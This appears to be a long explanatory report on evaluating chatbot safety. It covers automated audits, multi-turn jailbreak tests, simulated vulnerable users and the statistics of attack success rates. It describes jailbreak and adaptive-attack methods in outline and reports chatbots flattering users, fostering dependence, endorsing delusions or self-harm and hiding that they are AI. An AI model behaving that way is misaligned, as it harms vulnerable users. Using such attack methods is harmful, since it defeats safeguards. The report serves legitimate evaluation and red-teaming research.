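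The two results are compatible. A model that fails on 2% of such requests has about a 5% chance of passing 150 in a row (0.98¹⁵⁰), so a perfect score cannot rule out a failure rate of that size. The auditor also searched for the worst behaviour it could find over as many as 30 turns, while the fixed test measured an average over a list of requests.

The audits also did not find every failure. They found no violations of the constitution's absolute prohibitions by Claude Opus 4.6, but that model's system card describes a case where it gave detailed guidance on making a dangerous drug. The confirmed violation rate in the audits fell from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. In the tests of Claude, Claude models both conducted the audits and reviewed the flagged transcripts, and a different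 reviewer might have confirmed more or fewer violations.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri's development to an independent non-profit organisation in May 2026 because it wanted people across the industry to regard the results as neutral. The new version, Petri 3.0, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use, which should make the test harder for the target to recognise.

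Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which is a good reason to take the tool seriously. But this repeated use is also a reason for some caution about Claude's scores. A developer who keeps running the same kind of audit will tend to fix the problems it finds, so the scores may improve faster than the model's behaviour outside the audit.

Results also depend on how researchers set up the audit. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers turned off rollbacks and limited audits to 30 auditor turns, so that each transcript contained one continuous conversation. This simplifies measurement but prevents the auditor from going back to try a better approach. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), giving the auditor an external codebase sometimes reduced the amount of misbehaviour it drew out, and giving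 it transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour had no convincing benefit. Two Petri scores are therefore comparable only if the auditors had similar resources.

### Multi-turn tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a multi-turn jailbreak test with automated attackers based on the company's internal red-teaming. The attackers adapt to the model's replies, and a judge scores each reply by how much it would help someone do harm. OpenAI ran the test without its full set of production safeguards, so the result mainly measures the model's trained refusals, not what an attacker could get from ChatGPT.

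OpenAI reports a worst-case score that depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it resists all n. If a model fails in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its score is 99% for one attempt, 90% for ten and 37% for a hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰). This measure is demanding but sensible for severe harms, because an attacker needs only one success, even if it takes a hundred attempts.

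The judge also has to be right every time. If the model never failed but the judge wrongly marked 1% of its harmless replies as harmful, the score at 100 attempts would also be 37%. OpenAI acknowledges that high budgets require both the model and the judge to be robust, and expects results to vary more at those budgets.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, did about as well on this test as GPT-5.5, though OpenAI called the results directional. In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI sees this as promising evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

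ChatGPT may have become harder to jailbreak with GPT-5.6 even though the model's test result was flat. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it strengthened the safeguards around the model, including new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, and that for Astra it invested further in the model itself. A test run without the surrounding safeguards can detect improvements to the model but not to the safeguards.

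Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. Here too, the results depended on which safeguards were on. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved its responses.

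*Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026), found a similar divergence between closed models when it tested them with both single messages and conversations. The models ranked differently on the two types of test combined than on either type alone. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the result fits Anthropic's card and the earlier human tests.

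An attack success rate also gives a minor lapse the same weight as a dangerous one. Anthropic has published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks by severity, and in the September card the company reports finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Searches with the safeguards switched on

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on. These jailbreaks work on many different requests without being redesigned. The search used several methods, including testers trained by reinforcement learning, and took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years on a single chip.

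OpenAI then tested the best attack on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can involve hundreds of interactions with software tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model completed.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6 |
| Jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0 |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on | 10.0 |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0.0 |

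The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. This matters because some attacks get past a refusal but leave the model too impaired to help. The safeguards stopped most of the attack, and the fixes stopped the rest. But the last figure applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had studied closely when it designed the fixes.

OpenAI tested Astra by repeating attacks from earlier test periods and running new rounds with its latest automated attackers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Repeating old attacks lets testers check whether old weaknesses have returned, but they need new attacks to find unknown ones.

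Outside testers found weaknesses in GPT-5.6. Four private red-teaming organisations worked on it for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed what they found before launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

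OpenAI let AISI's testers read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and showed them the classifiers' labels as they worked. An ordinary attacker lacks this access, which makes weak points easier to find, so "within hours" probably understates how long an outsider would need. OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that AISI reported and acted against them before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

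## How do testers imitate ordinary and vulnerable users?

Testers imitate people who come to a chatbot for advice, comfort or company and aren't trying to break it. This helps them find failures that adversarial testing would miss. An adversarial tester tries to get the chatbot to supply something it is supposed to withhold, and counts a success when it does. That approach would miss ChatGPT's failures with Allan Brooks, because he never asked for anything forbidden.

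A chatbot under attack fails by giving in to a request it should refuse, but with a frightened or lonely user it is more likely to fail by being too agreeable. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three chatbots on simulated psychiatric patients. About half of the failures were promises of certainty, such as telling an anxious person that they would definitely be fine. Direct medical advice was much rarer. A jailbreak test would not count such a promise as a failure, and few filters would block it, because the same words are harmless in other contexts.

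Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, explain how a kind reply can do harm. Suppose a person with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether a door handle has contaminated them, and the chatbot says no. The answer brings relief, which makes the person more likely to ask again the next time they feel afraid. After many such exchanges, the chatbot becomes part of the compulsion, even though none of its replies was false or unkind.

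### The parts of a simulated user

Descriptions of simulated users vary, but most specify some version of the six parts in this table, which describes an invented user called Omar.

| Part | Omar |
|---|---|
| Situation | Is 29, has sold his car to fund a business, and has slept three hours a night this week |
| Belief | The business cannot fail, and friends who doubt it are jealous |
| Emotion | Excited, but irritable when anyone contradicts him |
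| Aim | To hear that he should resign from his job tomorrow |
| Memory | What he has told the chatbot and what it has answered |
| Rule for reacting | If the chatbot agrees, mention a bigger plan; if it expresses concern, say that all is well and return to the subject later |

The last part makes the test adaptive. If the chatbot praises Omar's energy, he mentions a large loan. If it asks about his sleep, he laughs off the question and asks for help with a resignation letter. The tester can then see whether the chatbot still considers his lack of sleep several turns after he changes the subject.

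The same rule can make a simulated patient act like an adversary. If Omar returns to his resignation whatever the chatbot says, he gives it repeated chances to fail. A real person might take the advice, get bored or go to bed. A design that leaves out these endings will exaggerate how persistent people are.

### CogSafe, step by step

CogSafe is an automated tester with nearly all of these parts, although its user does have a harmful aim. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation with Cognitive Reasoning for Multi-turn Safety of Large Language Models*, based it on a diagram from cognitive therapy that connects a person's beliefs, situation, thoughts, emotions and behaviour. They wanted the software to write new messages for each test because fixed prompts can end up in a model's training data. It works as follows:

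1. The software takes one of 66 categories of harm. The simulated user's belief is that they want harmful information in that category.
2. It invents a situation in which someone might ask for this, such as a teenager who is learning about cybersecurity.
3. It selects from 258 general strategies for phrasing a request, which the team had distilled from 13,311 existing test prompts, and writes the opening message.
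4. A language model judges the chatbot's reply. If the reply is unsafe, the conversation ends. If it is safe, the exchange goes into the simulated user's memory.
5. The software chooses an emotion, which sets the tone of the next message. It also decides whether to carry on or reword the last message, and whether to change the situation.
6. It works out why the chatbot answered safely, guesses at a weakness and writes the next message. It then returns to step 4, for up to five turns.

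The team ran 1,790 test cases on each of eight models, all now long out of date. The table's second column gives the published safety score for ChatGPT-4o, the percentage of conversations with no unsafe reply up to that turn. The third column, calculated from those scores, gives the percentage of previously safe conversations that got an unsafe reply at that turn.

| Turn | Safety score (%) | Failed at this turn, of those still safe (%) |
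|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.85 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 75.25 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 64.53 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 58.04 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 53.74 | 7.4 |

CogSafe counts a conversation as unsafe at every turn after its first unsafe reply, so the score can only stay level or fall. The fall from 83.85% to 53.74% therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot's safeguards wore down, since even a chatbot with the same small chance of failing at each turn would have a declining score. ChatGPT-4o was most likely to fail at the first turn and least likely at the fifth. That does not prove that its safeguards held steady, because the cases in which it failed most easily dropped out early, which could hide a real decline.

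Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, with its score falling from 99.44% to 92.46%, but its failures followed a different pattern. About 10 conversations had their first failure at turn 1, and about 68 at turn 5. If the chance of failure had been the same at every turn, these numbers would have been roughly equal. Either CogSafe's later messages were better chosen, or the chatbot had become easier to persuade.

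CogSafe does not behave much like an ordinary user. It reworded its previous message in 83.5% of cases and moved the conversation on in only 16.4%. When three volunteers checked 300 of its messages, the majority judged 99% of them harmful. Zhang and colleagues treat this result as a sign of quality because the messages matched their instructions, but it also means that CogSafe's method needs a different goal before it can imitate someone like Omar.

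### Fixed and adaptive pressure from virtual patients

Cheng and colleagues used similar methods to imitate people seeking help. They had GPT-5.2 write 50 profiles of virtual patients, each with a background, a mental health condition, a particular vulnerability, a way of speaking and a 20-round plan. Each profile also defined what would count as the chatbot crossing a boundary. One patient is a 29-year-old father in a rural area who has recently stopped drinking and distrusts the health system. He wants the chatbot to act as his private sponsor or therapist.

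The simulated patients applied pressure in two ways. In the fixed version, the father followed his plan whatever the chatbot answered. He started with everyday subjects, then asked for practical help, and finally pressed the chatbot to take responsibility for him. In the adaptive version, a planner read each reply and chose the father's next approach, concentrating on any point where the chatbot had begun to give way. Conversations ended at the first breach or after 20 turns.

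| Chatbot | Fixed: conversations with a breach (%) | Fixed: average turn of breach | Adaptive: average turn of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98.0 | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78.0 | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3 | 9.21 | 4.64 |

Adaptive pressure produced a breach in 88% of conversations, almost the same as fixed pressure, but took about half as many turns. If the test had stopped after five turns, the adaptive patients would therefore have looked far more effective, but after 20 turns they looked no better. Because nearly nine in ten conversations failed either way, the totals also had little room to differ.

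Fixed pressure also usually brought out a wider range of failures for the same kind of patient, while adaptive pressure tended to cause the same failure repeatedly. With patients who had delusions or paranoia, for instance, adaptive pressure mostly led chatbots to endorse the harmful belief. A developer who wants a broad list of problems may therefore do better with a fixed plan, even though it is slower.

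The 88% figure covers failures of very different severity. A few chatbots endorsed self-harm, while others reassured an anxious person too firmly, and each failure counted as one breach. Because the conversation ended at the breach, the test also cannot show whether the chatbot would have corrected itself in its next reply. The breach rate was significantly higher in Chinese than in English, so a chatbot that does well in English tests may need separate tests in its other languages.

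The adaptive patients are also more calculating than most people in distress. Cheng and colleagues describe the patient as playing the adversary, and its planner receives a new assessment of the chatbot's weak points after each reply. Someone in a panic may well press for certainty repeatedly, but without this kind of guidance.

### Varying the vulnerability and the aim

A single simulated patient cannot show whether a chatbot is bad with vulnerable people in general or only with some of them. Weilnhammer and colleagues addressed this with a grid of five vulnerabilities and six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment. The simulated users sought one of the following:

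- confirmation of a belief
- permission for a risky action
- reassurance that would help them avoid something they feared
- closeness to the chatbot
- agreement that their symptoms were nothing serious
- admiration for their suffering or their extreme state of mind

One study created 30 types of simulated user and had each type hold three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The team used Anthropic's Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model playing the users. The team told the simulated users not to ask directly for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so any harm had to come from how the chatbot handled a permissible conversation. A judge model scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 39 aspects of behaviour, 13 of which concerned mental health, including flattery, reinforcement of unhealthy beliefs and encouragement of dependence.

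The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. They gave concerning replies most often when users wanted closeness or admiration, and least often when users wanted reassurance. The combination of condition and aim also mattered. Users with OCD generally got acceptable replies unless they wanted closeness or help with a risky plan, so testing OCD only with requests for reassurance would have missed most of the concerning replies. Replies to users with depression were particularly likely to be concerning when the user wanted admiration for their suffering.

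Cheng and colleagues found rather different aims to be the most productive, with reassurance by far the most common failure in their tests. The two results need not conflict, because Cheng and colleagues counted any absolute promise as a breach, while a judge scoring from 1 to 10 could treat the same promise as a minor lapse. The tester's standard can therefore determine which users appear to be at risk.

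Scores rose on average as conversations went on, and rose faster with mania and psychosis. The team sorted the conversations into four groups: those that stayed at low risk, those that worsened gradually, those that went wrong early and stayed wrong, and those in which the chatbot went wrong and then recovered. CogSafe's scoring rule would put a recovery in the same class as a conversation that only got worse, even though a chatbot that corrects its mistake two turns later is much better for a user in difficulty than one that doesn't.

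Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk scores and xAI's Grok 4 the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for the Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, so it may have had some advantage from talking to a copy of itself. Biased judging is less likely to explain its lead, because scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 agreed closely.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also suggest that reducing one kind of harm may increase another. For example, a chatbot that avoids encouraging dependence might become cold or dismissive. The evidence is fairly weak. They compared existing chatbots and did not alter any to test the effect. A single scale from good therapeutic quality to concerning behaviour accounted for 62.4% of the variation in scores, which suggests that chatbots with one fault mostly had the others too. The next most important scale, which separated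 unhealthy closeness from overt harm and stigma, accounted for 8.5%.

### OpenAI's dynamic mental health benchmarks

OpenAI now tests its models with simulated users before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and for mental health (signs of delusions, psychosis or mania). Its standard tests score only the last reply in a fixed conversation, but in its newer "dynamic" benchmarks a simulated user reacts to each reply. OpenAI calls these users realistic but adversarial, and built the tests around cases its earlier models had handled badly.

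OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (August 2026) gives the percentage of the model's replies that complied with policy. Its table compares the models OpenAI was introducing with earlier versions of ChatGPT's default model.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4 | 98.7 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6 | 96.5 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1 | 98.8 | 85.2 |
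| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1 | 96.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

The June update greatly improved results on self-harm, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half of that gain. OpenAI describes the drop as statistically significant and Sol's other results as largely comparable with the June model's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still includes the dynamic benchmarks, alongside a separate test called MentalHealthBench.

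OpenAI's score counts replies, so it is a poor guide to how many conversations went wrong. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol held 100 conversations about self-harm with ten replies in each. At a score of 90.1%, 99 of the 1,000 replies would break the policy. Those replies could all come from 10 conversations, so that a few people received almost only bad replies, or they could be spread over 99 conversations, so that almost everyone received one.

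If a chatbot gives one unsafe reply, at the third of ten turns, OpenAI's method counts nine of the ten replies as safe, while CogSafe's counts only the first two. Developers would do well to publish both the share of replies that are unsafe and the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, since both are easy to calculate from the same transcripts.

### Testing as a teenager

A tester can also change the user's age, which changes what counts as a failure. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18. For example, its models are not supposed to engage in romantic role-play with them or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. In August, OpenAI published its first scores for these limits, using difficult examples drawn from real use. GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies in 80.8% of the cases about eating disorders, compared with 63.5% for the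 June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. On emotional reliance, it scored 92.1%, compared with 93.7%. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between the models, even with the 17-point gap on eating disorders, which suggests it used few examples. GPT-6 Astra then did better than Sol in all six categories, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

A tester who signs up for ChatGPT as a teenager can test protections outside the model as well as the model's replies. For teenagers, the service limits certain content, suggests breaks during long sessions and gives parents controls. A tester who sends messages directly to the model doesn't encounter these protections. Testers with accounts can also give an adult's age and then write as a teenager would, to check whether the service identifies them as under 18. OpenAI says the limits apply to users it predicts are under 18 as well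 as those it knows are.

A BBC tester posed as a child to Woebot and Wysa and found serious gaps within a handful of messages. But human testers are slow and cannot exactly repeat a conversation after the chatbot is updated. An adult playing a teenager is also simulating a user, and may state the problem more clearly than a child would or use slang that is several years old.

### EUDAIMONIA: continuing real conversations

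Testers can avoid inventing users by starting from messages that people really sent. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, a public collection of anonymised ChatGPT conversations, for messages that could lead the chatbot to break any of nine rules of social behaviour. For example, the chatbot must not flatter users without being asked, invent a personal life, offer itself as a replacement for human relationships, or fail to say it is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person.

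The main test has 969 opening messages: 322 unaltered real messages and 647 that language models rewrote to make a violation more likely. Each message is paired with the rules it might lead a model to break, for a total of 3,147 checks. Huang and colleagues built a second test from 229 conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a rule. For each turn, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply.

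Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, did best in both tests. It broke at least one rule in 32% of the opening messages and 39% of the conversations. It failed 13.8% of the individual checks for opening messages and 20.1% for conversations. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 19.2% and 24.0%.

Extra replies could account for the whole increase in the second test, so the higher rates do not establish that Grok 4.7 behaves worse later in a conversation. In that test, the model replies at least twice, and a check counts as violated if any reply breaks the rule. If each reply independently had a 13.8% chance of breaking a given rule, two replies would produce a violation 25.7% of the time (1 − 0.862²), which is more than the 20.1% observed. This comparison is rough, because the two tests use different conversations and the replies are probably not independent, since a model that flatters once is likely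 to do so again.

The model rankings give better evidence that testing whole conversations adds information. Most models kept roughly the same position, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th. Both used flattery and imitated casual human speech far more often in conversations than in their first replies. A developer who tested them only on opening messages would have overrated these two models in particular.

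The great advantage of this method is that the user's words are real, but the user cannot react to the new model. Suppose a lonely user became more attached to ChatGPT after a flattering reply at turn 2. The new model receives that reply as part of the conversation and has to deal with its effects at turn 3, even if it would never have written it. The test can show how a model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether the model would have kept it from going wrong.

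The 39% is also not a rate of harm. Huang and colleagues chose conversations in which ChatGPT had already failed, and some of their rules are quite strict. One counts a chatbot's use of "we" as a violation if it implies that the chatbot is human. They say a violation marks behaviour that earlier research has linked to risk, not a demonstrated injury to a user. WildChat's publishers also removed conversations they had identified as coming from minors or flagged as toxic, so some of the most vulnerable users are missing.

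### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

EUDAIMONIA's rewritten messages allow a direct comparison between artificial and real ones. Across 26 models, violation rates on the two sets were strongly correlated (0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation), which suggests that artificial messages can separate good models from bad ones. They are less reliable for ranking models of similar quality. GPT-4o broke fewer checks than Claude Opus 4.6 on real messages (34.8% versus 36.8%) but far more on rewritten ones (42.2% versus 28.1%).

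Part of the reason is that the real and rewritten messages cover different topics. Almost half of the real messages were casual small talk, while almost half of the rewritten ones were about personal development. Rewritten messages also led models to hide their nature more often, and GPT models had more trouble than Claude models with the rule against doing so. Each simulated user can therefore be convincing even when the set as a whole misrepresents what people talk about.

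Huang and colleagues showed seven members of their research group pairs of messages, one real and one rewritten, and asked them to pick the real one. When the rewritten message had passed an automated check for naturalness, the annotators were right only 29% of the time. The paper concludes that people could not tell the two apart, but guessing would have given 50%. If there were enough pairs to rule out chance, the annotators did detect a difference, but they usually took the rewritten message for the real one. The rewritten messages would then match people's idea of a real message better than real messages do, which is a problem for anyone who checks a simulated user by asking whether it seems realistic.

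In OpenAI's August tests with simulated users, the new models performed significantly worse on self-harm, yet when OpenAI tried them on live traffic, it observed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference. The simulations may have exaggerated a weakness that real users rarely trigger. Or the live test may have been too small to detect an increase in bad replies in such rare conversations, or safeguards outside the model may have caught those replies. In either of the last two cases, the decline would be real but hard to find in ordinary traffic, so the live result is not a good reason to ignore the simulations.

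Simulated conversations are also short compared with the histories of people who have reported harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped theirs after ten turns at most, and Cheng and colleagues after 20, while the people in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 250 conversations. Testers can give a simulated user a history of months of dependence, but the chatbot being tested has no part in creating it. A simulated user also cannot get better or worse, so the tests measure whether a reply is of a kind that clinicians consider risky, and researchers have to infer its effect on a person.

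### Agreement between automated judges and clinicians

All of these tests use a language model to judge the replies, and most published checks of these judges compare one model with another. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between the risk scores from two judge models. Huang and colleagues found that the ranking of chatbots hardly changed when a model from OpenAI or Google replaced the Claude judge. This makes it unlikely that a judge's bias toward its own company's models explains the results, but it does not show that the judges are right, because models with similar training may miss the same problems.

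There is less evidence from clinicians. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, one psychiatrist, the lead author, evaluated the automated scores and found them highly valid. In a separate check, the team gave the automated judge conversations already known to be high or low in risk. Given a random conversation from each group, the judge would score the riskier one higher about 98% of the time. That is an impressive result on clear cases, but the study is about replies that sound supportive and are subtly wrong, which are the hardest to classify. Cheng and colleagues reviewed the conversations of 20 of their simulated patients by hand to confirm that the breaches met the definitions in the profiles. But GPT-5.2 had written those definitions, played the patients and judged the replies.

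Judges do worse on material not selected for clarity, and they raised many false alarms on Moore and colleagues' real chat logs. Clinicians are an imperfect standard too, since those who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed in roughly a quarter of cases. With that much disagreement, a one- or two-point difference between models on a mental health benchmark means very little, but a change as large as the June improvement on self-harm, from 85.2% to 96.7%, is much harder to attribute to the judge.

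## Does the conversation itself expose failures, or only the extra attempts?

Testers who hold whole conversations usually report more failures than testers who send single messages. This may be only because they make more attempts. Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance of failing each time it receives a message, and the attempts are independent. A tester who sends ten messages then has about a 40% chance of causing at least one failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Sending those messages in ten separate conversations would give the same 40%, so a higher success rate over ten turns than over one doesn't show that the earlier turns affected the later ones.

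### How far repetition alone can go

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated tester succeeded 35% of the time with single messages and 86% of the time with five-turn conversations. The paper attributes the improvement to the tester's adaptation and to long exchanges weakening the chatbot's defences. But if the tester made five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵), slightly more often than the conversations did.

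That calculation probably overstates how much repetition alone would raise the success rate, because it treats every goal as equally hard. If 35% of the goals always succeeded and the rest never did, repetition would leave the rate at 35%, and 86% would be strong evidence that conversation helps. Real goals presumably fall between these extremes, so researchers have to run the repeated attempts to measure the effect of repetition.

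Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised, single-message requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its word choice turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a failure. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also with about 50 attempts per goal. The best method reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The studies used different judges, but repeating the plain request seems to have worked more often than most of the purpose-built attacks.

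One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. A later re-examination found that the new method had 392 replies per goal in which to succeed, while the older one had one. A request with a 1% chance of working would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. First, the rates must represent quantities worth comparing, and a rate based on the best of 392 attempts is not worth comparing with one based on a single attempt. Second, the test must measure those quantities accurately. For example, some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, so a helpful answer was hardly a failure.

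*SEMA-Auto* (2026) proposes scoring only the last reply, which makes conversations and single messages more comparable because each conversation has one chance to count as a success. The tester also has to know when to make its decisive request, and loses credit for any earlier success it did not notice. This rule is sensible for comparing attackers but poor for measuring harm to users, because it ignores dangerous advice given at turn 3 if the conversation ends with a good reply at turn 5.

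### MT-JailBench: controlling the budget and the judge

Zhang and colleagues used MT-JailBench to measure how much the budget and the judge affect published results. They ran five multi-turn methods against four target models under two budgets, using 159 harmful goals from HarmBench. Under the larger budget, each method ran as its creators had configured it, with up to 50 interactions per goal. The limited budget allowed at most 10 interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

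They also used three judges from earlier work. Two gave yes-or-no verdicts and the third gave a score out of five. A method's original success rate relied on its own judge, while the stricter rate required all three to agree. The table gives the percentage of goals achieved on two of the targets.

| Target and method | Larger budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Larger budget, all judges | Limited budget, all judges |
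|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o: Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o: ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o: Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o: XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5: Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5: Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5: ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
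| GPT-5: Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5: XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |

The smaller budget cut Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 81.1% to 45.9%. For Foot-In-The-Door on GPT-4o, the judge mattered far more. Requiring all three judges to agree cut the attack's success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%, about a fifth of the rate under its own judge.

Under both controls, Chain of Attack dropped from first to third on GPT-5, while Crescendo rose from last to second on GPT-5 and from fourth to first on GPT-4o. Much of the original ranking therefore reflected how long each method had searched and how lenient its judge was. Small differences mean little. For example, Crescendo did five points better on GPT-4o with the smaller budget, but that is a difference of only eight goals and could easily be chance.

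With the limited budget and all three judges required to agree, Crescendo and XTeaming, the two methods that write each message after reading the last reply, did best on all four targets. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when Zhang and colleagues replaced its way of writing messages with those of other methods. So reacting to replies probably helps, apart from any benefit of extra attempts. But a tester can learn from a reply and then apply the lesson in a new conversation, so this doesn't show that the chatbot's memory of the conversation matters. The results also don't show whether ten turns beat ten separate messages, because all the comparisons are between multi-turn methods.

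### When the judge is the difference

Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can make equally safe systems look different. Let α be the true failure rate. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly marks as failures.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. Their figures imply that the judge catches 90% of one system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable replies, giving a measured failure rate of 60%. For the other system, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, giving a measured rate of 46%. Comparing single messages with conversations could produce a similar false difference if long transcripts cause the judge to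 make different mistakes.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem. When a small DeepSeek model was tested with its scripted conversations, Llama Guard counted 83.3% as successful attacks and a GPT judge counted 26.6%. Human reviewers agreed with the GPT judge on only 13.4% of a sample of DeepSeek's replies. The GPT judge had flagged none of the harmless replies, so every disagreement was a harmful reply it had missed. Llama Guard, by contrast, flagged 60% of the harmless replies. On GPT-4.1-mini's replies, however, the GPT judge agreed with human reviewers 91.3% of the time.

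This is a reason for caution about MT-JailBench's strictest figures too. Requiring every judge to agree removes many false alarms, but it also discards any real failure that even one judge misses.

### MultiBreak's matched goals

MultiBreak contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. Song and colleagues found that these conversations succeeded more often than single-message attacks on the same goals, and that the advantage grew with the number of turns. In one category of harm, the success rate of six-turn conversations was 44.8 percentage points higher than that of single messages.

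Matching the goals made the comparison fairer, but the conversations still had an advantage. Song and colleagues had trained models to write them over several rounds, and generally kept conversations that succeeded in at least three quarters of trials against four open models. The single messages came from a different generator, so the comparison tests two ways of producing attacks as well as two formats. The 44.8-point gap also comes from five categories that Song and colleagues selected because single messages did worst there, which makes a large gap more likely.

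A smaller test used 50 new goals from another collection. The single messages were the original requests, and the trained models wrote the conversations. The table gives the success rate on each target model.

| Target model | Single message (%) | 2–6 turns (%) | 7–10 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

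The gaps are much smaller, and the longest conversations did worse than shorter ones on Llama. The conversations still benefited from a specially trained writer, while nobody had optimised the single messages. With 50 goals, each goal is worth two percentage points, so the DeepSeek result shows almost no difference.

### Single messages that do as well

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, found that people can often condense a successful attack conversation into a single message that works about as well or better. This is good evidence that an attacker who already knows what to ask does not always need the conversation. An attacker may still need it to learn what to ask, since the study started with conversations that had already worked. Its main result also takes the best of three condensed versions, which gives the single messages extra attempts.

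Other researchers trained attackers separately for single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacking model that learned by trial and error reached a peak success rate of 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), single-turn and multi-turn methods both averaged a success rate of about 30% after training on one example.

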